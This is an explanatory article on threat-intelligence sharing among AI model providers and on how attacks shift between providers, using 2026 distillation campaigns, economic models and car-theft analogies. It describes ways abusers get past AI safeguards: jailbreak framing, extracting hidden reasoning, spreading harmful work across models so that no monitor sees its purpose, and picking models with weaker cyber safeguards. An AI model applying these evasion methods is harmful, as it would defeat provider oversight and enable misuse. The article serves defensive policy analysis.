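# Threat-intelligence sharing among AI providers, and how one provider's defences can push attacks onto another

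## AI providers, their attackers and threat intelligence

Threat-intelligence sharing among AI providers is the exchange of information about abusers between companies that offer access to AI models. The practice comes from computer security, where companies in the same industry have pooled warnings about attackers since 1999. AI companies adopted it for two reasons. Many of them face the same abusers, and an attacker blocked by one company can turn to the least protected provider, as OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026.

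A provider is any company that gives users access to a model. Some providers are developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train their own models. Others are cloud hosts, which serve developers' models to their own customers, or routers, which forward requests to models that other companies run.

### How people reach a model

The most direct way to use a model is through its developer's own service, either a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. But most leading models are also sold elsewhere. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered it in two ways (AWS, 2026). Customers could use Amazon Bedrock, which AWS runs and which keeps their data within AWS's infrastructure, or Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for.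 Google Cloud also put the model on sale that month (Gerstenhaber, 2026), although Google develops the competing Gemini models.

OpenAI's models spread in the same way. Its partnership with Microsoft had required developers to access most OpenAI services through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two companies revised that arrangement in April 2026, and a day later OpenAI and Amazon announced that the models were coming to Amazon's cloud (Axios, *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*, 2026). The attraction for business customers is mostly administrative, because they already have access controls, logs and spending commitments with a cloud company, and Amazon (2026) lets them count OpenAI usage towards those commitments. Amazon charged the same prices as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 models.

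Some requests reach AI providers through routers such as OpenRouter, which gives a customer a single access key for more than 400 models at over 60 providers. Where several providers serve the same model, OpenRouter favours the cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies meter usage) is therefore nine times as likely to get the first try as one that charges $3. If the first provider fails, the request moves on to another. Customers can also list substitute models, which OpenRouter tries in order after an outage or a moderation flag. This is convenient for most customers, but it also means that a request one company blocks can reach a second company without further action by the user.

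Resellers sell access to AI models without the developer's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a market of Chinese "transfer stations" that serve people who cannot buy access to US models directly. The stations route traffic through rented servers, many in Hong Kong and Singapore. The busiest seller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans as an ordinary business expense.

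### Forbidden help, false accounts and copied models

Some abusers want help that a model should refuse. For example, a person who is refused a program that steals passwords might ask again while posing as a teacher preparing a security course. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter far more when the request concerns a pathogen or a chemical weapon.

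Other abusers try to steal other people's access to AI models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Azure. According to CNAS, the service existed to generate deepfake images of people without their consent, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Attackers also gain access by opening fraudulent accounts, using a false identity or a false description of their purpose. They usually use both stolen and fraudulent accounts to commit some further abuse.

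Adversarial distillation has done more than any other abuse to make AI companies cooperate. Distillation itself is an ordinary training method in which a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to imitate its answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the idea to work by Rich Caruana's team in 2006 and cites DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, as an early success. DistilBERT was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones. Some developers also permit customers to distil, and in October 2024 OpenAI published instructions for doing so through its API.

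OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS uses the term more narrowly, only for work that benefits a foreign adversary. The best-known case became public in February 2026, when Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together they had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with the model, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

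Sources disagree about how much a student model gains from this. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges held 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the set of worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. But if DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its own share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than that one training set. The strongest claim comes from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, whose *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) places distillation at the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that distillation helps Chinese developers, but that several other factors, including the inventiveness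 of Chinese engineers, matter at least as much. China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' charges and said US companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

The safety concern does not depend on how that dispute is settled. A student model learns from the teacher's answers, and whoever runs the distillation chooses the prompts. If the prompts ask for code and mathematics, the answers will contain plenty of both but hardly any refusals. The student also doesn't get the filters that a provider runs around the teacher, since they are not part of its answers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit through which six large US AI companies share threat information. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while having learned "little, if any" of the source model's safety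 training. Neither the Forum nor Anthropic published a measurement of how much carries over, and the student's developer can add its own safeguards. If it adds none and releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, people can use that model without going through any provider.

### What one provider can do alone

A provider can start by checking who its customers are. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes abusers had exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts. Providers may also restrict access to models with dangerous capabilities. Amazon, for example, sells OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models only to eligible customers.

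Providers also run classifiers, automatic filters that sort requests by risk. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that send certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A single distillation request often looks legitimate. In Anthropic's example, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any office worker might do. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic.

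Detecting attacks that unfold over many requests requires records of earlier traffic. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep 30 days of traffic on its most capable class of models for this purpose, both on its own platforms and on other companies', the trade publication VKTR reported. A developer can thus set conditions on a model's use even when another company offers it. A September notice from AWS (2026) describes a category of Claude models, "Covered Models", whose rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the models are offered.

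Providers can also withhold the part of the output that someone copying a model most wants. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and OpenAI shows users only a summary of these. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report on OpenAI's defences, describes an experiment in which the company trained one copy of a student model on full reasoning traces and another on summaries and final answers. The first generally scored far higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the traces therefore helps, but it can be circumvented. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in September 2026 extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or entering any database.

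Providers ban accounts as a last resort. In 2026 OpenAI removed thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, taking down whole networks at once so that copyists would get less material and pay more for it. Bans raise an attacker's costs but seldom end a campaign, because the networks' operators expect them. Anthropic found one reseller operation running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replacing each banned account with a new one.

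### What a provider knows about its attackers

When a provider bans attackers, it has some knowledge of who they are and how they worked. Such knowledge is threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that helps a defender recognise or stop them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term more strictly in its 2016 guide, which calls the raw material "threat information" and reserves "intelligence" for what analysts have interpreted and put in context. AI companies use the term more loosely. Anthropic, for example, counts the exchange of bare technical indicators as intelligence sharing. NIST argues for sharing either kind because what one organisation detects can help another prevent an attack.

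The most concrete level is the indicator, a specific trace that others can look for. In ordinary computer security, this might be the address of a server that controls malicious software or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Attackers on AI models mostly abuse a commercial service and plant no software, so they leave different traces, such as an email address, a payment card, a network address or a burst of identical prompts. Indicators are easy to share because a machine can check a list of them in moments, but attackers can easily change most of them.

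Methods rank above indicators, and security specialists call them "tactics, techniques and procedures". Examples include spreading requests over hundreds of accounts and asking a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. The security specialist David Bianco ranked these kinds of evidence in a "Pyramid of Pain", which is described in Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*. File fingerprints and network addresses are near the bottom because an attacker can replace them easily, and methods are at the top because changing them means working in a new way. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) concludes that detection higher up the pyramid is harder for attackers to evade.

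The distillation campaigns fit this ranking fairly well. Attackers replace banned accounts immediately, but their methods seem to change more slowly. In its February 2026 letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described a shift over the past year from extracting reasoning to longer pipelines that also generate and clean training data. Some behaviour does change quickly. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but it was using an old method on a new target, so a defender watching for that method could still have recognised it.

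The actor's identity changes most slowly and is also the hardest to establish. A large developer with staff, products and a public roadmap can hide after a provider bans its accounts, but it cannot easily dissolve and reappear under another name, as a small reseller can. To identify actors, Anthropic relied on network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Knowing an actor's name does not block requests, but a lawsuit or sanction requires it, and it can help other providers predict which of their models' skills the attacker is likely to want next.

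### ISACs

Companies in an industry usually pool such knowledge through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which collects, analyses and distributes security information. The model originated in the United States. In May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 to address the dependence of banking, electricity, transport and other essential services on computer networks largely owned by private companies. The Clinton Administration (1998) told federal officials to encourage those companies to create their own center and left its design to the companies.

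The center would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and the government. It would also pass government warnings to industry. The White House suggested modelling it partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a technically expert body that would compile statistics and have no power to regulate or prosecute. Companies could still talk to the government directly. The first ISAC opened in 1999, and the National Council of ISACs, which coordinates them, now has 28 member organisations.

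### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" to mean any transfer of safety information, including legally required reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities by timing, direction and purpose.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
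|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once the incident is known |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Common learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

When a developer's staff discover a new jailbreak, they may tell other developers, who can then test their own models. This is information sharing, and the Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement for it since March 2025. If someone has already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, a law may require the developer to notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. Fixing the vulnerability and banning the accounts involved is incident response. The developer's own staff do most of this work, whether or not they tell anyone else.

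The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. In its view, near-misses and odd signals belong in the voluntary channel because they rarely justify a formal report but may be what another company needs to know. Companies would also tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. The Forum prefers narrow reporting rules, and its members have an interest in them because they would carry the reporting duties. The incentive it describes is still real, and a mandatory report that reaches a regulator weeks after an attack doesn't help the next provider targeted unless somebody passes the warning on.

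## Why hardening one provider can move attacks to another

OpenAI argued in a memo to the US House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026 that hardening a single service is not enough, because adversaries will "default to the least protected provider".

Most of the memo concerned DeepSeek. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese developer of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. Accounts that OpenAI linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, which hid the source of the requests. OpenAI had also found networks of unauthorised resellers. It had tried to shut such users out, but the copying continued and became more sophisticated.

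Those examples show copyists finding another way into OpenAI's own models, not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic or Google. Both would count as displacement, which is the movement of an attack to another target because the first became harder to attack. The first case counts because a router is also a provider. But most people would take the memo's phrase to mean a move to a rival such as Anthropic or Google, and that needs separate evidence. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the committee's attention, because DeepSeek offers without a subscription what OpenAI charges for.

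If OpenAI is right, Congress can't leave each company to defend itself. FDD, a Washington research institute, responded to OpenAI's memo with a brief, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), calling for a stronger NIST, which it considers understaffed. Two months later, Toner advised the Senate to prefer measures that also help against other threats, and gave as examples sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse. CNAS concluded that no single developer, cloud company or government agency has enough visibility, authority or incentive to counter adversarial distillation alone.

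### How an attacker chooses

A simple model makes the claim precise. Each provider's AI model has some value V to an attacker, and reaching it has some cost C. The cost includes fees, false identities, replacement accounts and the work of getting past filters. The attacker picks the provider with the largest V − C. If the attacker can do better without any provider, for example by downloading a model and running it, it takes that outside option, worth U. The attacker's gain is therefore

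max(V_A − C_A, V_B − C_B, V_C − C_C, U).

Suppose the models of providers A, B and C are worth 100, 90 and 70 to an attacker, and reaching them costs 20, 30 and 15. The attacker would net 80 from A, 60 from B, 55 from C and 40 from a downloadable model. The providers then harden one after another, each adding 30 to the cost of reaching its model.

| Providers that have hardened | Net gain at A | Net gain at B | Net gain at C | Outside option | Attacker chooses |
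|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 55 | 40 | A |
| A | 50 | 60 | 55 | 40 | B |
| A and B | 50 | 30 | 55 | 40 | C |
| A, B and C | 50 | 30 | 25 | 40 | A |

When provider A hardens its defences, the attacker moves to B and still nets 60. When B follows, the attacker moves to C and nets 55. When C follows too, A is again the best target, and the attacker nets 50.

The first step stops every attack on A, but the attacker loses only 20. All the providers together could take away at most 40, because the attacker started with 80 and can still get 40 from the download. A has therefore achieved half of what is possible, and B now has an attacker it didn't have before. A gains more than society does, so it will overrate its defences if it judges them by the number of attacks it still sees.

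The last 10 that A adds to the attacker's cost also has no immediate effect on the attacker's gain. The first 20 already makes A and B equally profitable for the attacker, so the last 10 only ensures that it leaves A. The last 10 helps everyone once B and C have hardened. If A had stopped at 20, the attacker would then have returned to A and gained 60 instead of 50.

The example also shows that attackers look for the best value after accounting for defences, so they don't always target the least protected provider. In the first two rows, C has the lowest cost to reach, at 15, but the attacker chooses A and then B. B costs twice as much to reach as C but has a much better model. A badly defended model with little to offer is therefore fairly safe.

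Value also depends on the attacker. CNAS notes that the three developers Anthropic accused of copying Claude were after different capabilities. It also worries that smaller, specialised American developers, such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, may lack adequate defences. Such a company could be C for most attackers but A for one that wants its speciality.

### How far providers can push the attacker down

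The providers can drive the attacker to its outside option with less total defence if they don't all add the same amount. A has to add 40 to the attacker's cost, B has to add 20 and C has to add 15, which comes to 75. In the table, the three providers added 90 in total and still left the attacker with 50, because A added too little and B and C added more than they needed to. The provider with the most attractive combination of model and access has to add the most.

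These numbers measure the attacker's costs, but defences also burden the provider and some of its customers. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and so create barriers to normal commercial use. A may therefore stop raising the attacker's cost well before it reaches 40, especially if 21 is enough to send the attacker to B.

A is worse off if another company sells the same model with weaker checks. Suppose A adds its 30, but a router offers access to A's model at a cost to the attacker of 25. The attacker still gets A's model and nets 75 through the router, so A's hardening has reduced the attacker's gain by 5. OpenAI's account of DeepSeek employees and third-party routers is closer to this case than to a move from one developer to another.

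The outside option limits what any alliance of providers can achieve, because the attacker can still get 40 from the downloaded model whatever A, B and C do. If a better open-weight model raised that figure to 55, the alliance could reduce the attacker's gain by at most 25, and A would achieve 20 of that by acting alone. So cooperation adds less as freely available models improve. A provider that refuses to take part has a similar effect, since the attacker can always get 55 from C if C does nothing.

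Copyists can improve their own alternatives to attacking a provider. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed abilities from an American model, other Chinese developers can distil from that developer's model instead. They then don't need an account with any American provider, and defences the providers add later don't affect them.

The attacker's gain is only a rough measure of harm. In the last row of the table, the attacker is back at A with the same model as at the start, and only its cost has changed, from 20 to 50. If the attacker is a large developer that can easily afford this, the public may be no safer. Higher costs reduce harm when they make some attackers give up, or when an attacker with a fixed budget can buy fewer answers. Both effects are plausible for distillation, which needs very many answers, but they are weaker for someone who needs a single dangerous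 answer.

### Weakest links

Economists study a related problem in the theory of public goods, which are benefits that people share whether or not they paid for them. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses how much effort people put into a defence on which they all depend. It builds on three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined in 1983, and explains them using city walls. In the total-effort case, a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will climb over there. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

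In Varian's model, each participant i chooses an effort x_i at a cost of c_i per unit and receives v_i if the defence holds. The expected payoff is

P(F) · v_i − c_i · x_i,

where P is the probability that the defence holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. When the sum counts, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. The same happens in the best-shot case.

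In the weakest-link case, nobody gains from doing more than the least active participant, so everyone matches the lowest effort, up to the level they would have chosen for themselves. The participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the highest level the group can sustain. Lower levels are also stable, because someone who expects the others to do little has no reason to do more. Varian thought the group would probably settle on the highest of these levels, since everyone prefers it. He showed that it will do so if participants act in turn and can see what the others did.

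Even that level may be too low. Suppose that three providers each value a successful defence at 1 and pay 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 per unit of effort. The third stops when another unit would raise the probability of success by less than 0.6, and the other two then have no reason to go on. The group would do best to continue until the improvement falls to 0.3, the average of their costs. If all three had the same costs, each would voluntarily make the effort that is best for the group. The shortfall therefore comes from differences in cost, and it tends to grow with the number of providers, because a larger group is more likely to include one for which security is very expensive. It is likely to be large in a market that contains both the largest developers and small routers.

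Experiments support part of this theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute under all three rules and found, as predicted, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. People seem quite willing to contribute when they can see that one person's failure to do so would spoil the result.

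Varian also asked which legal rule would produce the right amount of effort. In the weakest-link case, a court has to set a standard of due care and charge only those who fall short of it. Making participants pay whenever the system fails is not enough. If the others meet the standard, each participant does best to meet it too, because doing less would make it liable for their losses and doing more would cost money without making the system safer.

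AI providers fit Varian's weakest-link model only in part. In that model, all participants suffer when the weakest one fails, and nobody has a reason to do more than the least active participant. But when an attacker leaves provider A for provider B, B may suffer most of the damage, and A may even gain an advantage over B. A then has a reason to stay harder to attack than B. Providers could end up spending a lot on defence, with much of it affecting only which of them is attacked.

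How much A loses from an attack on B depends on the type of abuse. If someone runs up a bill on a stolen account at B, A loses nothing. A Chinese developer that copies the coding skills of B's model will compete with A as well, so A has some interest in B's defences. If B's model helps someone produce a pathogen, the harm extends far beyond the AI industry and is much greater than either company's own losses.

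Varian added an attacker only at the end of the paper, in a contest with one defender. Whether the defence holds depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its potential loss than the attacker's cost is relative to the prize, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can while the attacker keeps attacking. This contest has only one target, but an attacker facing several providers may give up on one and try another.

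### Visible and hidden defences

Economists of crime have long studied how private precautions affect other people's safety. *Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978) is an early example. The best-known evidence comes from car theft. Lojack is a device that lets people track and recover a stolen car. Because thieves cannot tell from the outside which cars have it, installing one doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen. Any general fall in thefts therefore benefits car owners as a group, including those who never bought the device.

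Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, measured that benefit in American cities. NBER's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston after Lojack arrived, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. In areas with a lot of crime, an additional device brought society up to 15 times what it cost. People bought too few because the buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

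A car owner who uses a steering-wheel lock gets the full benefit of turning a thief away, but the thief may steal someone else's car instead. Ayres and Levitt argued that visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed wire can shift crime to people without them, whereas hidden ones can protect everyone because criminals do not know in advance who has them.

The introduction of the same device in Mexico tested this difference. Ford put Lojack into certain new models in some states, and the list of models was public, so thieves could know which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* found that the device harmed other owners under these conditions. The later version of the study, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, and that 18% of the reduction moved to the same models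 in states without Lojack. For every 100 thefts that would have happened without the device, 48 were prevented where it was installed, but about 9 more happened in the other states.

Displacement occurred in Mexico but was far from complete. The worked example assumes complete displacement, because its single attacker always finds another target worth attacking. Real attackers have different goals and budgets, and some will give up when their first choice becomes too expensive to attack. A provider that hardens its service may therefore prevent more abuse than A did in the table.

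AI providers use both visible and hidden defences. An attacker immediately notices an identity check at registration or a block on customers from a particular country, and can look for a provider without one. A system that searches weeks of traffic for coordinated accounts is closer to Lojack, the hidden tracker for stolen cars, because the attacker doesn't know which patterns it looks for or whether the next provider has a similar system.

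In the choice model, if each of the three providers has a 50% chance of having a hidden defence that would cost the attacker 60, and the attacker can't tell which ones have it, the expected cost of attacking each rises by 30. The attacker's expected gains fall to 50 at A, 30 at B and 25 at C, just as if all three had openly added 30. It no longer has a reason to move from A to B. If it discovers that B has no hidden defence, however, it can attack B and net 60.

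Attackers can try to discover hidden defences by opening a few test accounts, which is cheap, and a ban is a sign that the provider noticed something. A thief who takes a car with Lojack, a hidden tracking device, may lead the police to a workshop full of stolen parts, while the operator of a large network of fraudulent accounts loses only one that is easy to replace. Hidden defences at AI providers will therefore deter much less than Lojack did unless attackers lose more than an account when they are detected.

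If A shares what it learned from an attack, the attacker's costs rise at B and C as well. Suppose A's own defences add 30 to the attacker's costs there, and its warnings add 15 at each of the other two. The attacker now nets 50 at A, 45 at B and 40 at C. Its best gain has fallen from 80 to 50, compared with 60 when A hardened its defences without sharing.

But the attacker now stays at A. If A had not shared its warnings, the attacker would have moved to B. Sharing helps society here but leaves the company that shares worse off, much as Lojack's buyers paid for a benefit that mostly went to others. A may still gain over time if B and C warn it when they see an attack first. Unless it expects this, A has little reason to help them.

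Some evidence suggests that joint protection can work without moving much crime elsewhere. Cook and MacDonald's *Public Safety Through Private Action* studied 30 business improvement districts in Los Angeles, which are non-profit organisations through which property owners pay for local services, usually including security. The social benefits were about 20 times what the districts spent on security, displacement appeared to be minimal, and arrests fell. The comparison with AI is limited because a shop robber may not know the next neighbourhood, while an attacker on AI models can often change targets by editing a line in a settings file.

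### When attacks stay where they are

The argument depends on attackers being able to switch providers easily. In the worked example, the attacker gains only 10 by moving from A to B after A hardens. If switching costs more than 10, the attacker stays at A and nets 50, so hardening reduces its gain by the full 30 but doesn't drive it away.

For many kinds of misuse, attackers can easily switch providers. Besides commercial routers, CNAS describes free software that does the same job on the attacker's own computers. Two Chinese-developed programs, One-API and New-API, manage access keys for several providers, spread requests among them and handle the billing. A reseller that already runs such software has little to rebuild when one provider shuts it out. Switching can still be hard for an attacker whose jailbreak works on only one model, or who has spent months learning how to extract reasoning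 from that model.

A large lead in quality also keeps attackers in place. If A's model were worth 150 instead of 100, the attacker would net 130 before A hardened and 100 afterwards, still far more than the 60 available at B. Hardening would have to add more than 70 to the attacker's cost before the attacker moved to B. A's defences therefore barely change the risk to B, and a copyist will put up with expensive access to the best model as long as the others lag far behind. When several developers have models of similar quality, a much smaller difference in defences is enough to redirect the attacker.

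Some attackers have no real choice of provider. A thief with stolen credentials for Microsoft Azure can't use them at Google Cloud, and someone who wants to manipulate a particular company's customer-service chatbot has to attack the model behind it. Better defences will make these attackers stop or try harder. The thief may look for another victim later, but would have to steal new credentials.

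Other attackers use several providers at once. The choice model assumes that an attacker picks one target, which makes sense if one good model is enough or if staff and money are short. A developer collecting training data may prefer answers from every strong model it can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of copying their models, and FDD mentions claims that it copied Google's Gemini models too. If such a developer was already taking as much as it could from B, hardening A removes one source without sending more traffic to B. Attacks shift to other providers only if the developer uses the money and staff it had devoted to A to take more from them.

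The argument is also weaker when a defence catches attackers instead of turning them away. An arrest stops a person from attacking any provider, and a sanction that cuts off a reseller's payments makes all its accounts harder to run. Such measures reduce the attacker's gain at every provider, so no provider has to harden in response. They are difficult to apply to the resellers that serve Chinese customers because, according to CNAS, these resellers often operate where enforcement is uneven.

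## Whether attackers really move between providers

When two AI companies find the same attacker on their models, the attacker may have used both from the start, so the overlap doesn't show that one company's defences pushed the attacker to the other. Displacement occurs when a blocked attacker switches to another provider, or when total attacks at less protected providers rise because another provider strengthened its defences. The total can rise even if no attacker switches, since newcomers who hear that one service is difficult to misuse may begin elsewhere.

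### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Most of the public evidence concerns adversarial distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. That month, Google disclosed a campaign in which someone sent its models more than 100,000 prompts to extract their reasoning. CNAS puts that campaign at roughly 1 to 2.5 billion tokens. Google did not explicitly name those responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether the same people targeted both companies.

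MiniMax switched to copying a new Claude model within 24 hours. This shows how fast someone copying models can change targets, but it is no evidence about whether attackers move between companies.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
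|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic gave no figure for it either.

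The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its account checks and strengthened its classifiers, but this had not driven away those copying its models by July. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and Anthropic gave no dates for the February campaigns, so the rates can't be compared. Still, DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

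One reason for attackers to stay with Claude was that it was worth the trouble. Nathan Lambert analysed the February disclosures in his newsletter Interconnects and thought their actual impact on the Chinese models was very mixed. He pointed out that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data. Many companies' models can do that work, but one tends to be best. A copyist can therefore switch providers easily but may have good reason to stay with the best model.

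The accused companies have offered little to rebut this account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Neither did Z.ai when reporters approached it in October. After US agencies published their own accusations, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them groundless and stigmatising, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reported. Beijing also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Public knowledge of how the copyists choose their targets therefore comes mostly from the companies they targeted and from the US government.

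### Attackers who use several providers at once

Attackers commonly use several providers at once. In their joint advisory of September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI listed the American models that six Chinese companies had used for distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and MiniMax had used Anthropic's and Google's.

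According to the agencies, the companies did this deliberately, to keep any single provider from seeing the whole campaign and to take the best capabilities of each model. Neither motive is a response to being blocked. The advisory's dates are also too imprecise to show which provider each company turned to first. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

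Anthropic described similar behaviour among other kinds of attackers. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other AI companies' models for the remaining tasks. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's access keys for several providers, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. Someone with such keys can use a second provider's models without opening an account there. MiniMax used a shell company to run a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of its own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' conversations as training data.

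Attackers may also divide harmful work among several models, so that no provider sees enough of it to recognise the purpose.

Together the advisory and Anthropic's September report document at least eight actors using more than one developer's models: the six Chinese companies, the dating-app operators and a Kenyan political campaign. Companies publish only selected cases, and Anthropic chose its own for being notable or novel, so the share of all attackers who work this way could be higher or lower than the reports suggest. Simultaneous use makes displacement easier, though it isn't displacement in itself, because an attacker who already has working accounts at two companies can shift work between them with almost no effort.

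### Attackers who switch after being blocked

The clearest documented switch involves Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, which wanted training data on cyberattacks before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and first tried to get answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable because its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then moved to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to the leading model of another American developer, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

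This is very close to what OpenAI warned Congress about. Zhipu compared defences and chose another leading model, not the least protected one on the market, as an attacker would if it weighed a model's value against the difficulty of reaching it. It also kept using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, mainly to grade the other model's answers. A developer that protects its newest model but keeps selling older ones with weaker safeguards can evidently push attacks onto those older models.

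The switch may have contributed to GLM-5.3's capability. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The assessment doesn't show how much of that capability Zhipu got from the second American developer. Anthropic also has an interest in this account, which presents its safeguards as stronger than a competitor's.

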